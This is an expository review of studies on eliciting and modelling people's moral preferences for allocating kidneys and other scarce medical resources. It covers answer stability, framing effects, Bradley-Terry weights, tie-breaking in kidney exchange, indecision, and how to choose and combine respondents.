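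Close calls produce the least dependable answers, which is a problem for anyone building a rule because they also reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another, and adaptive questioning is designed to select them. Some of the people who changed their answers may have been indifferent between the options, in which case picking A on Monday and B on Thursday is consistent. But as Boerstler and colleagues observe, the day still matters to the patients.

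*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with eight features, 60 comparisons a session and up to five sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less stable when the features were evenly divided, two against two or four against four. A case's difficulty therefore seems to depend on how evenly the features are divided rather than on how many differ, since the patients in the easiest cases differed on all eight.

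Both studies lost many participants. Only 29 of Boerstler's 82 recruits gave all 600 answers. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed every attention check, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Their results cover the 404, or 29% of those who started. If the people who stayed were more conscientious than those who left, the true rate of changed answers is higher than 6–20%, but neither study establishes that they were. Data from the larger study could provide a partial check, because the questions repeated within a session would show whether people who left early were already changing their answers more often on the first day.

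The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Transplant doctors or kidney patients might be steadier or less steady.

### Whether the whole way of deciding changes

Repeated cases test only a few answers. To see whether a person's general approach shifts, researchers can fit a separate statistical model to each session and check how often the models would choose the same patient. Keswani and colleagues call this model stability and correct it for lucky agreement:

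model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two of a person's models agree on 90% of pairs when chance alone would give 50%, model stability is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. In the study, stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Participants who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so the study did not measure change over months or years.

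A model fitted to 60 answers captures a person's way of deciding only roughly, so two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. To allow for this, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88% of pairs. For real participants the figure was about 80%, only about six points higher than the roughly 74% for models of two different people. Boerstler and colleagues take the drop from 88% to 80% as evidence that people changed their way of deciding. It might also come from people with fixed priorities who answer close calls inconsistently, since that also makes the fitted models less alike.

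### What unstable answers do to a model's accuracy

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both kinds of stability, then compared the 153 people who were unstable on both with the 147 who were stable on both. Models predicted the unstable group's choices less well. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher with a small neural network trained on each person separately, and 5 points higher with GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. (The paper's introduction gives this as "5-16%", but the figures are percentage-point differences between error rates.) Although the gap was smaller with GPT-2, it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

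Some of this extra error is unavoidable. In the most evenly split pair in Boerstler's second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had one elderly dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years, had waited 3 and had no dependents. They also differed in weight and expected working hours. Average stability was 86%. If a participant with exactly that stability saw the pair 100 times and chose A on 86 of them, a model that always predicted A would match 86 of the 100 responses. A model that tried to imitate the participant's inconsistency by predicting B at random 14% of the time would match only 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%.

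By the same arithmetic, a model may predict a person's usual answers more often than its score suggests. Suppose every case were this hard and a model matched 80% of a person's responses. If *a* is the share of cases in which it predicts their usual answer, then 0.86*a* + 0.14(1 − *a*) = 0.80, which makes *a* about 92%. Across all six repeated pairs in that study, stability averaged 93%, and the personal models predicted 89% of participants' answers, so much of the remaining error may come from people answering the same case inconsistently.

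Developers should therefore report stability alongside accuracy, and test a model against each person's usual answer to repeated cases. Giving the model a measure of how stable each person's answers are doesn't help much. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) tried this with kidney data from the same Duke University project in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*. On the larger of their two datasets, accuracy rose by 0.04 points with one algorithm and fell by 0.66 with another.

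### Wording, order and feedback

Answers can also change with the wording of a question. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same options described by the number who would die, and only 22% took the certain option. Anyone writing a triage survey has to make the same choice of wording when describing a patient's odds as a 30% chance of survival or a 70% chance of death.

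The disease problem is an extreme case. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of half a standard deviation. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this cut the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations. An effect of that size would turn an even split into roughly 59 to 41, which is enough to reverse a close vote but not a large majority. Some critics reply that the paired wordings aren't equivalent, since a respondent might, for instance, take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. McDonald and colleagues accept that this needs checking case by case, but it hardly matters to a survey designer, because the wording has changed the result either way.

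Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't show how many individuals a change of wording affects. In the disease problem, the gap between 72% and 22% means that at least half of people would answer differently under the other wording. But if some people switch in the opposite direction, the share could be as high as 94%. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier review by Demaree-Cotton for overlooking this. She treated the difference between groups as the share of people who change, and so concluded that about 80% of the moral intuitions tested survive a change of frame.

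Smaller choices of wording matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". In a similar experiment described in *It's not right but it's permitted*, the choice of term explained about 2% of the variation in answers. The type of task can have a larger effect. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that people's ranking of two acts can reverse depending on whether they judge the acts separately or side by side. This is another reason not to expect ratings and pairwise comparisons to agree.

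The order of cases also affects people's answers, even among experts. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and other people. The order even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. A second study by the same researchers, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and think about other ways of describing it, but this reduced neither order effects nor framing effects. The effects were just as large among people who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, so asking respondents whether they are sure is no substitute for repeating cases in a survey.

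Software that describes users' values back to them risks influencing their later answers. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave people random statements about their priorities and said that an AI had produced them. When the statement came after ten decisions about which patient should get a kidney, it made no difference to the next ten. In a second experiment, with 322 people, the statement came before any decisions. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy than dependents then favoured the patient with more years to live in 56% of choices, against 45% in a group told nothing. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the opposite message had no clear effect. The evidence is weak, but collecting the answers before showing users their profile is an easy precaution.

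Randomising the order of cases and features, and giving each of two wordings to half of the respondents, stops a single arbitrary order or phrase from pushing everyone's answers the same way. It also lets the designer measure how much order and wording affect the answers, though it doesn't remove these effects from any one person's answer.

### Reflection or noise

Some changes are improvements. A survey on moral questions should encourage people to think harder about a factor such as waiting time and revise their view if needed. Response stability can't identify people who have done this, because it ignores the order of the answers. Someone who changes their mind once, answering A, A, A, B, B, B, scores 50%, which is lower than the 67% for someone who keeps wavering and answers A, B, A, A, B, A.

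In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested whether people change their moral judgements for reasons. They asked 288 people about six sacrificial dilemmas and repeated the questions about a week later. On average, 14% moved from one side of the seven-point scale to the other, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average jump was 3.6 points, so these were not small adjustments around the midpoint. In a third round, people who had changed sides were more likely than others to do so again, whereas a reasoned change should tend to last. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection hardly predicted who changed. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only 19% of the reversals.

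People can revise a view for reasons they don't notice or remember, so this doesn't rule out reflection. But anyone who wants to treat a changed answer as progress has to show that it is. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that agreement with general moral statements was about as stable as verdicts on dilemmas, so asking about principles instead of cases wouldn't avoid the problem.

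The kidney data are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that their most stable participants relied more and more on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. These participants may have been working out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to favour their later answers. Or they may have been tired and wanted to finish, in which case their earlier answers would be the better guide. Their choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect participants' reasons as well.

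When a person's answers change, the later one is the better one for a system to follow if the change lasts and the person can explain it. If the later answers are faster and ignore features the person still says are important, the designer should ask again in a fresh session. If someone goes back and forth without a reason, it is better to record that they have no settled view of the case and let other considerations decide it than to use their majority answer, which would treat near-indifference as a firm preference. Designers can also show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. They should do this without describing the person's values, because a false description may influence the person's choice.

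### Whether a group is steadier than its members

A rule for a whole hospital or country doesn't require each person to be consistent, and changes in individual answers may cancel out in a large sample. Boerstler and colleagues raise this point themselves, and it is partly right. Suppose 70 of 100 people usually choose patient A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. The expected number of votes for A is 70 × 0.86 + 30 × 0.14, or about 64. With a large enough sample, the percentage choosing A will barely change from one survey to the next.

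The total is still wrong, because wavering has pulled it towards an even split. When one side wavers more than the other, this can change the winner. Suppose 55 people choose A 75% of the time, and 45 people choose B 95% of the time. A gets about 44 of the 100 votes and loses, although most people usually choose it. In Boerstler and colleagues' evenly split pair, patient A won 52.9% of the choices, a lead too small to trust when people depart from their usual answer about one time in seven.

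There is little direct evidence on whether group totals are stable, and Boerstler and colleagues didn't measure whether theirs were. In the first feedback experiment, 91 people judged the same ten kidney pairs twice, and the overall results were nearly identical, but both rounds took place in one sitting. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that average ratings of 30 items correlated at 0.98 with those from a new set of participants, but these were judgements of probability with no moral content. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, a sleep study with repeated sacrificial dilemmas, found instead that group judgements shifted, with participants rating it less acceptable on average to sacrifice someone in the second session. The kidney researchers could add much better evidence from data they already hold by comparing the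 share of participants who chose each patient from one session to the next.

Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a phrase pushes most respondents in the same direction, as in the disease problem, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the distorted answer. A group total doesn't help a program meant to predict what one particular surgeon would decide, because such a program must handle that surgeon's own inconsistency.

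## Turning choices into weights: a worked example with kidney patients

A survey answer shows which of two patients a respondent would treat first, but a program that ranks patients needs a number for each of them, including patients no respondent saw. In their kidney study, Freedman and colleagues turned survey answers into a working algorithm, using so few features that a reader can check most of the arithmetic by hand. They ran the surveys in 2016 and 2017 as a proof of concept and did not recommend using the resulting weights on real patients.

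### From a hundred lists to eight patients

The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four features that the policy morally should consider and four that it should not. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

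Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour of using it and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example. Next came aspects of health generally seen as controllable, such as diet and drug use (53 to 5), and then health problems seen as involuntary and unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Dependents came a distant fourth (18 to 5), so Freedman and colleagues kept only the first three. That may have removed a feature many people care about, because in the ventilator surveys far more people took dependents into account when a question mentioned them than thought of them unprompted.

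Each of the three features had two levels. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs, in seven minutes on average, for a total of 8,092 choices. Half the participants saw each pair with the patients' positions reversed.

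### Estimating the scores

To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every patient *i* has a positive score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a respondent picks *i* over *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

A patient with three times another's score should win three out of four comparisons between them. Only the ratios matter, so we can fix one score at 1.

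The paper illustrates the model with three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 respondents per pair. Patient *a* beats *b* 63 times and *c* 72 times, while *b* beats *c* 58 times. If *a*'s score is fixed at 1, matching the first two results exactly requires a score of 0.37 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.59, for *b* and 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.39, for *c*. But with those scores *b* should beat *c* 60 times, not 58. Two free numbers cannot in general satisfy three equations, so the model uses the scores that make all 300 answers most probable, which are 1.00 for *a*, 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. The predicted wins are then 64, 71 and 59, each about one away from the real figure.

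The researchers estimated the scores for the eight real profiles in two ways. The direct method gives each profile its own score. The other builds each score from the patient's features, which a system must do to score patients who were not in the survey.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Direct score | Score built from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
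| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The paper's own table appears to print the last column in a different order from its rows. The figures fit the model only when matched to patients as above.)

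In the last column, each unfavourable feature multiplies the score by a fixed amount: 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.291 for cancer. The young heavy drinker with cancer therefore scores 0.132 × 0.291, or 0.038. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithms are the weights: −2.42 for age, −2.03 for drinking and −1.23 for cancer. A patient's total *V* is the sum of the weights that apply, and the formula becomes

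P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ)).

This is a logistic choice model, the standard tool for analysing pairwise comparisons. The two columns of scores rank these eight patients identically, so adding up three weights loses little in this case.

A designer can also use the weights to calculate exchange rates between features. If every year of age counted equally, heavy drinking would count against a patient as much as being 33 or 34 years older. But the survey included only two ages, so it gives no evidence that every year counts equally, and most of the age penalty could begin at 60.

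### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Patient-donor pairs in a kidney exchange can swap donors two at a time or trade in a larger ring, in which each donor gives to the next patient. Surgeons have to perform all the operations in a ring at once, because otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Exchanges therefore keep rings small, typically between two and four pairs. They also use chains, which start with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

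Freedman and colleagues changed the matching program so that it works in two steps:

1. It ignores the profiles and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney.
2. Among all the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

The scores therefore only break ties. In one of the paper's examples, the program can match three pairs in a ring or two pairs in a direct swap, and it always chooses the ring, whoever the patients are.

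This restriction exists because every survey question set one patient against one other. Nobody said whether two patients of the favourite type should come before three of another type, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions. The top-ranked patient, who is young and healthy, scores 1.000, and the second, who is equally young but has cancer in remission, scores 0.236. A program that added up scores would therefore save one patient of the first type over four of the second (4 × 0.236 = 0.944), which almost no respondent can have meant. A Bradley-Terry score reflects how reliably people prefer one patient to another, and they may agree almost unanimously on a preference that each holds only weakly.

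The researchers then ran the old and new programs 20 times each on a simulated exchange that matched pairs every day for five years. They modelled the pool on the US one where they could, and let half of all proposed matches fail, as many do in practice. Both programs matched about 62% of the pairs. The old program matched every profile at roughly the same rate, whereas the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Breaking ties can have such a large effect because low-scoring patients who lose one day go back into the pool and may lose again the next.

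Nearly all of this effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, those with a type O patient, a type AB donor, or both. A type O patient can accept only a type O kidney, and few patients can use a kidney from a type AB donor. Other pairs usually found a match under either program. So the survey answers mostly redistributed kidneys among the patients who already had the worst chances. Freedman and colleagues do not say whether this counts for or against the method.

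A final experiment kept the ranking of the profiles but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in even steps. The program matched each profile about as often as before, even though the two sets of scores can lead to different choices. Suppose the program can save either one patient with the top-ranked profile and one with the bottom-ranked profile, or two patients with the second-ranked profile. The first option has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against 0.472), but the second has the higher total under the new ones (1.998 against 1.993). Such choices evidently came up too rarely to affect the results much.

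A designer still has to choose the feature weights carefully, because they produce the ranking. Moderate errors in the weights don't change the order of eight very different patients, but a realistic system has thousands of possible patients, and many of their totals will be close enough for small errors to reorder them.

The researchers say a real kidney exchange would need to go beyond their study by allowing more values for each feature, giving respondents expert advice on matters such as the outlook for skin cancer in remission, and involving patients, donors and surgeons.

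### Whether people add up weights

The logistic model gives a feature the same weight whatever the patient's other features are. In its simplest form, it also counts each extra unit equally, so a second dependent adds as much as the first. The 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

Some participants cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that a parent's death would cause enormous suffering whether it left one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis survive for five to ten years on average. Two wanted age to count only against patients much older than the rest. A designer who knows about such thresholds can keep the weighted sum and recode the features, for example by replacing "number of dependents" with "has dependents".

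Interactions between features are harder to handle. Two people said that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in the previous one because the two patients were more alike in other respects, a change that no fixed weight can reproduce.

People also used shortcuts. Many ignored small differences, such as a two-year difference in time on the waiting list, and then decided by the most important feature that remained. Some gave each patient a point for every favourable feature. One of them gave patient A three points and patient B two, then added that dependents and years of life should count for more, which is close to a weighted sum.

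When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, including going with one's gut and following if-then rules, many participants said weighing and adding up the features was closest to what they did. They could rank the weights but not give precise figures. Some also confused how they had decided with how they thought a policy should work. That confusion may be useful to a designer, since people who decide by shortcut may still prefer that a hospital weigh everything.

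Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn some of these habits from a person's choices. It works in two stages. An "editing rule" *h* first converts each feature into points, and the model then compares the patients' totals:

P(A beats B) = σ([*h*₁(*a*₁) + *h*₂(*a*₂) + …] − [*h*₁(*b*₁) + *h*₂(*b*₂) + …]).

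The *a*s and *b*s are the two patients' features, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. If every *h* is a straight line and σ is the logistic curve, this is the ordinary logistic model. But an editing rule can also jump at a threshold or level off, and one feature can change the rules for the others. In these experiments, increasing a feature could never switch from helping a patient to hurting them.

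The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies. These people had answered an average of more than 300 usable questions. The researchers also invented five decision-makers who followed shortcuts from the interviews. The table gives the average share of new choices that each type of model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Invented decision-makers |
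|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's answers only slightly more accurately than the logistic one. Its lead was clearer for the invented decision-makers, but that result is less impressive because most of them used thresholds and similar rules that the model was designed to find. Inconsistent answers also limit how accurate any model can be, so it is hard to tell good models apart by accuracy alone.

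The models differ more in what they show about a person's reasoning. In the two-stage model of one participant, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents. The logistic model missed both patterns but was almost as accurate (76% against 78%). If the patterns are real, a designer who relied on the logistic model would have misunderstood this person without noticing. Cousins and colleagues couldn't check this for real participants, because they had only the choices. They could check the rules learned for the invented decision-makers, whose true rules were known, and there the model recovered a six-year threshold for waiting time, among other rules.

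A weighted sum predicts choices well, but its explanation of why a particular patient came second may be wrong even when its prediction is right.

### When people would rather not choose

Respondents in the exchange study had to pick a patient every time. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects the results by giving 15 kidney dilemmas to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to choose, and the 62 in the other could also flip a coin. The forced group cast 751 votes for the more popular patient in each pair and 149 for the less popular one. The other group cast 581 and 74, and flipped a coin 275 times.

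Analysts usually either discard coin flips or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Discarding them gives the popular patients 581 out of 655 choices, or 89%, while splitting them gives 77%. In the group that was forced to choose, the popular patients' share was 83%, which differed significantly from both figures. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the popular patient if participants had been forced to choose. Many people who flipped a coin must therefore have leaned one way without wanting to act on it.

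The researchers' clearest example is a pair of patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the patient who drinks less, but most would flip a coin if they could. A Bradley-Terry model is fitted only to the forced choices. If 95 people out of 100 chose the lighter drinker, the model would give that patient 19 times the other's score, even though most of them didn't think the difference should decide the matter.

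The alternative is to model indecision as a third answer. In the simplest version, people flip a coin when the patients seem too similar. Choosing A gets a score of *u*(A) − *u*(B), where *u* is the value the person places on treating each patient. Choosing B gets *u*(B) − *u*(A), and flipping a coin gets a fixed score λ. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. With λ = 1 and *u*(A) − *u*(B) = 0.2, the model predicts A 26% of the time, B 17% and a coin flip 57%. If the difference is 2, it predicts A 72% of the time, B 1% and a coin flip 27%.

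McElfresh and colleagues also modelled several other reasons people may have for not choosing. Both patients may have such strong claims that turning either away seems wrong, or such weak claims that neither seems a good choice, or each may be better than the other in some respect. The researchers tested the models on 132 people who each answered 40 questions and could flip a coin instead of choosing, leaving out 26 who never did.

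No single model best explained everyone's choices. The "too similar" model was best for 29 of the remaining 106 people and the "both claims are strong" model for 22, while the standard logistic model was best for only 5. A neural network was best for 30, but for the typical participant it predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing. The study trained each model on only 20 answers, too few to be confident about any one person's reasons. The estimates of what people valued were more robust, since under every model people generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents.

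Indecision is also common when people aren't given the option to flip a coin. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, reread the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of them, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort at having to choose. They distinguish indifference, when nothing important favours either option, from conflict, when strong considerations favour both. The two look the same in a forced choice, although an indifferent person would accept either outcome and a conflicted person might object to both. In their simulations, letting people report indecision also considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their weights. A designer who includes a coin option should therefore analyse those answers as a separate response and, if possible, ask whether the person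 was indifferent or conflicted.

### What single comparisons leave out

Some moral concerns, like the wish to spread the pain evenly in the electric-shock experiment, apply to a series of decisions taken together. In an example adapted from Flanigan and Si, a respondent cares mainly that kidneys go to young and old patients in equal numbers, and has only a slight preference for the young. Each survey question covers only one kidney, so the concern for balance gives no reason to pick either patient, and the slight preference decides every answer. The model then infers a consistent preference for the young and recommends always favouring them, which by the respondent's own standards is close to the worst possible rule. Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of pairwise data can reveal how much weight a person gives to concerns of this type.

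The tie-breaking program could have this problem. A respondent might be happy to break one tie in favour of a younger patient but object to a system that matches some types of patient almost twice as often as others.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends. In this study of heart transplants, people instead compared the overall results of a system, such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. Each person answered about 40 questions, and the researchers used the answers to learn a weight for each result. A separate program then searched for the allocation policy that scored best on the combined weights. The policy it found achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect hindsight,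 compared with 66% for current US policy. These percentages measure only how well each policy serves the weights, so they don't show whether the weights are right.

This method still relies on a weighted sum, partly for practical reasons. The researchers prove that if the method assumed only that more of a good result is never worse, finding the best outcome could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of results considered. They also compared the weighted sum with several methods that gave language models participants' answers and any explanations participants offered in their own words. None of these methods predicted people's choices more accurately than the weighted sum.

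Designers can also combine the two kinds of question. After estimating scores from choices between patients, they could simulate the exchange, show respondents how often each type of patient would receive a kidney, and ask whether they still accept the scores.

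## Deciding whose judgements count and combining them

The weights in the kidney exchange study came from 289 people on Mechanical Turk, probably few of whom had treated kidney disease or lived with it. The ranking might have been different if the researchers had asked surgeons or dialysis patients instead, or if they had combined the same 289 people's answers in another way.

### The candidate judges

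Members of the public pay for the health system, and any of them might one day need an organ. Most don't know whether a rule will help or harm them, so they have less reason than patients to favour themselves. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) argue in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* that, in a democracy, a rule for sharing out scarce treatment won't last unless a majority accepts it. Keswani and colleagues recruited members of the public for their kidney interviews partly because earlier interview studies had concentrated on medical professionals and patients.

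In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a follow-up to the exchange study, Freedman (2020) points out that even a representative sample of the public would know little about transplants. Freedman suggests perhaps giving more weight to doctors, policymakers and people who take part in kidney exchanges, and looking for ways to let experts correct the results.

Patients live with the consequences and know what the illness is like. Rogowski and John (2024) observe in *Preferences as fairness judgments* that healthy people may misjudge how well they would adapt to a disability. But adaptation can distort patients' answers too, because people who have gone without care for a long time may stop expecting treatment they could fairly claim. Patients' interests also conflict, since a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old on the same waiting list want different rules about age. Krütli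 and colleagues found a hint of self-interest in their data. Older respondents were more likely to think it fair to treat the sickest first when flu beds or hip replacements were scarce, both of which older people need more often. Age made no significant difference when kidneys were scarce.

Clinicians can estimate who will benefit, and they have to apply the rule. But they disagree with one another, as the 25 physicians in the study of clinical dilemmas did, and knowing how long a kidney will last doesn't qualify someone to decide whether ten more years for one patient matter more than five for another. Ethicists are trained to examine arguments and spot inconsistencies, but the public didn't choose them, and the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

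### How far their views differ

Krütli and colleagues described three imaginary shortages to 1,267 people in Switzerland: 100 kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people in a flu epidemic, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people. The respondents included lay people, general practitioners, medical students and other health professionals. For each shortage, they rated nine principles from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally just) and picked the fairest. The researchers compared the answers with a 2009 paper in which Persad and colleagues defend some of these principles and reject others. They did not survey ethicists.

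The table gives the results for kidneys. The percentages are the share of each group who rated a principle 5 or higher.

| Principle | Lay people | General practitioners | Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 83.8% | 74.5% | Reject |
| Longest wait first | 69.5% | Divided | Reject |
| Best prognosis first | Neither fair nor unfair | 79.7% | Accept |
| Youngest first | Neither fair nor unfair | Mostly fair | Accept |
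| Lottery | Unfair | Unfair | Accept |
| Youth, prognosis and lottery combined | Neither fair nor unfair | 72.6% | Accept |

Doctors and lay people disagreed most about prognosis and waiting time. After adjustment for age, gender, religion, politics and health, the odds of calling prognosis a fair basis for allocating kidneys were 3.35 times as high among general practitioners as among lay people, and 5.77 times as high among medical students. For flu beds, general practitioners' odds of approving a queue were 0.19 times those of lay people. Lay people gave much the same answers for all three shortages, but general practitioners' answers varied with the resource. The other health professionals mostly answered like lay people, so working in health care was not enough to produce the doctors' pattern.

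Krütli and colleagues suggest that doctors favour prognosis because they have the knowledge and experience to estimate it. If so, doctors and lay people may disagree partly because they know different facts. A lay person who hears "sickest first" may assume that the sickest patients have the most to gain. But most people in the UK ventilator survey, who knew each patient's chances, favoured the patient with the better prognosis. A designer should therefore give respondents the medical facts before concluding that their values differ from doctors'.

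Persad and colleagues' objections are harder to explain away. They argue that treating the sickest first ignores how patients will do afterwards, and favours people who are very ill today over others who may be even worse off later. Waiting lists, they say, favour the well-off and are open to corruption. A high fairness rating doesn't refute either argument. Other ethicists dispute Persad and colleagues' conclusions, though, so the last column of the table shows one position within ethics, not the view of the profession. The survey is also limited because respondents were volunteers and most of the doctors came from two Swiss cantons.

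### Who has a say in the design

Answering a survey gives people much less influence than helping to build the system. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe four models of who should shape medical AI:

- In the ordinary evidence model, designers build the system, regulators check that it works, and doctors treat its output like any other medical evidence.
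- In the ethical design model, designers write values such as fairness and privacy into the software.
- In the collaborative model, doctors and ethicists work with the designers on building, using and evaluating the system.
- In the public deliberation model, policymakers and the general public join in as well.

Gundersen and Bærøe reject the ordinary evidence model because doctors can't properly take responsibility for a program whose workings they don't understand. They object to the ethical design model because designers decide what a disputed value means far from any patient, and doctors may be unable to undo that choice. For example, if designers tune a program to catch disease early, it may raise many false alarms that doctors cannot correct. The same objection applies to a kidney score taken from a survey, even though the public supplied the numbers.

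They favour the collaborative model for most medical AI, and would bring in the public when a technology fundamentally changes how doctors and patients make decisions together. That test suits diagnostic tools better than allocation, because a program that ranks kidney patients could leave every consultation unchanged and still determine who gets a transplant. The collaborative model also relies on doctors to pass on what patients need and value, which is a weak safeguard when patients' interests conflict. For an allocation rule, patients and the public should be involved from the start. Clinicians could supply the medical facts, patients could help choose which consequences the survey describes, and the weights could come from a well-informed sample of the public.

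### Three ways to combine the answers

The simplest method is to pool everyone's answers and fit one model, as the exchange study did. This requires few answers per person, but it hides the difference between disagreement among people and indecision within each person. If 70% of the answers favour patient A, everyone may lean slightly towards A, or 70% of people may always choose A while the rest never do.

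Another method is to fit a model to each person's choices and count each model's prediction as a vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried this for driverless cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18.3 million Moral Machine choices from 1.3 million people. They estimated the weight each person gave to 23 features of a crash. In principle, the models would then predict each person's choice in a new case, and a voting rule would select an option based on those predictions.

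There is no time to consult 1.3 million models when a car is about to crash, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance to make one summary model. They proved that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters, because the most common rules all accept the option with the highest average score, so the decision is effectively determined by the averaging. A kidney exchange that matches patients once a day has time to count the separate models' votes, so it doesn't need this shortcut.

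Modelling each person separately requires many answers from each one. Moral Machine users answered about 14 questions each, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with 20 voters and ten features, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 answers per person and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100. Some of the same researchers also worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A small group with a stake in the outcome may be more useful than a huge crowd, provided it includes all the interests involved.

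A designer can also model how opinions vary. Freedman reanalysed the 289 people's kidney choices and estimated a bell curve of weights for each feature instead of a single weight. Each time a patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, the program drew a set of weights at random from these curves and used them to score the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Freedman checked how highly the drawn weights ranked the patients who received kidneys, from 1 for the most favoured of the eight profiles to 8 for the least. The median result was 3.24, compared with 3.66 for the original single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. All three versions matched about the same share of patients.

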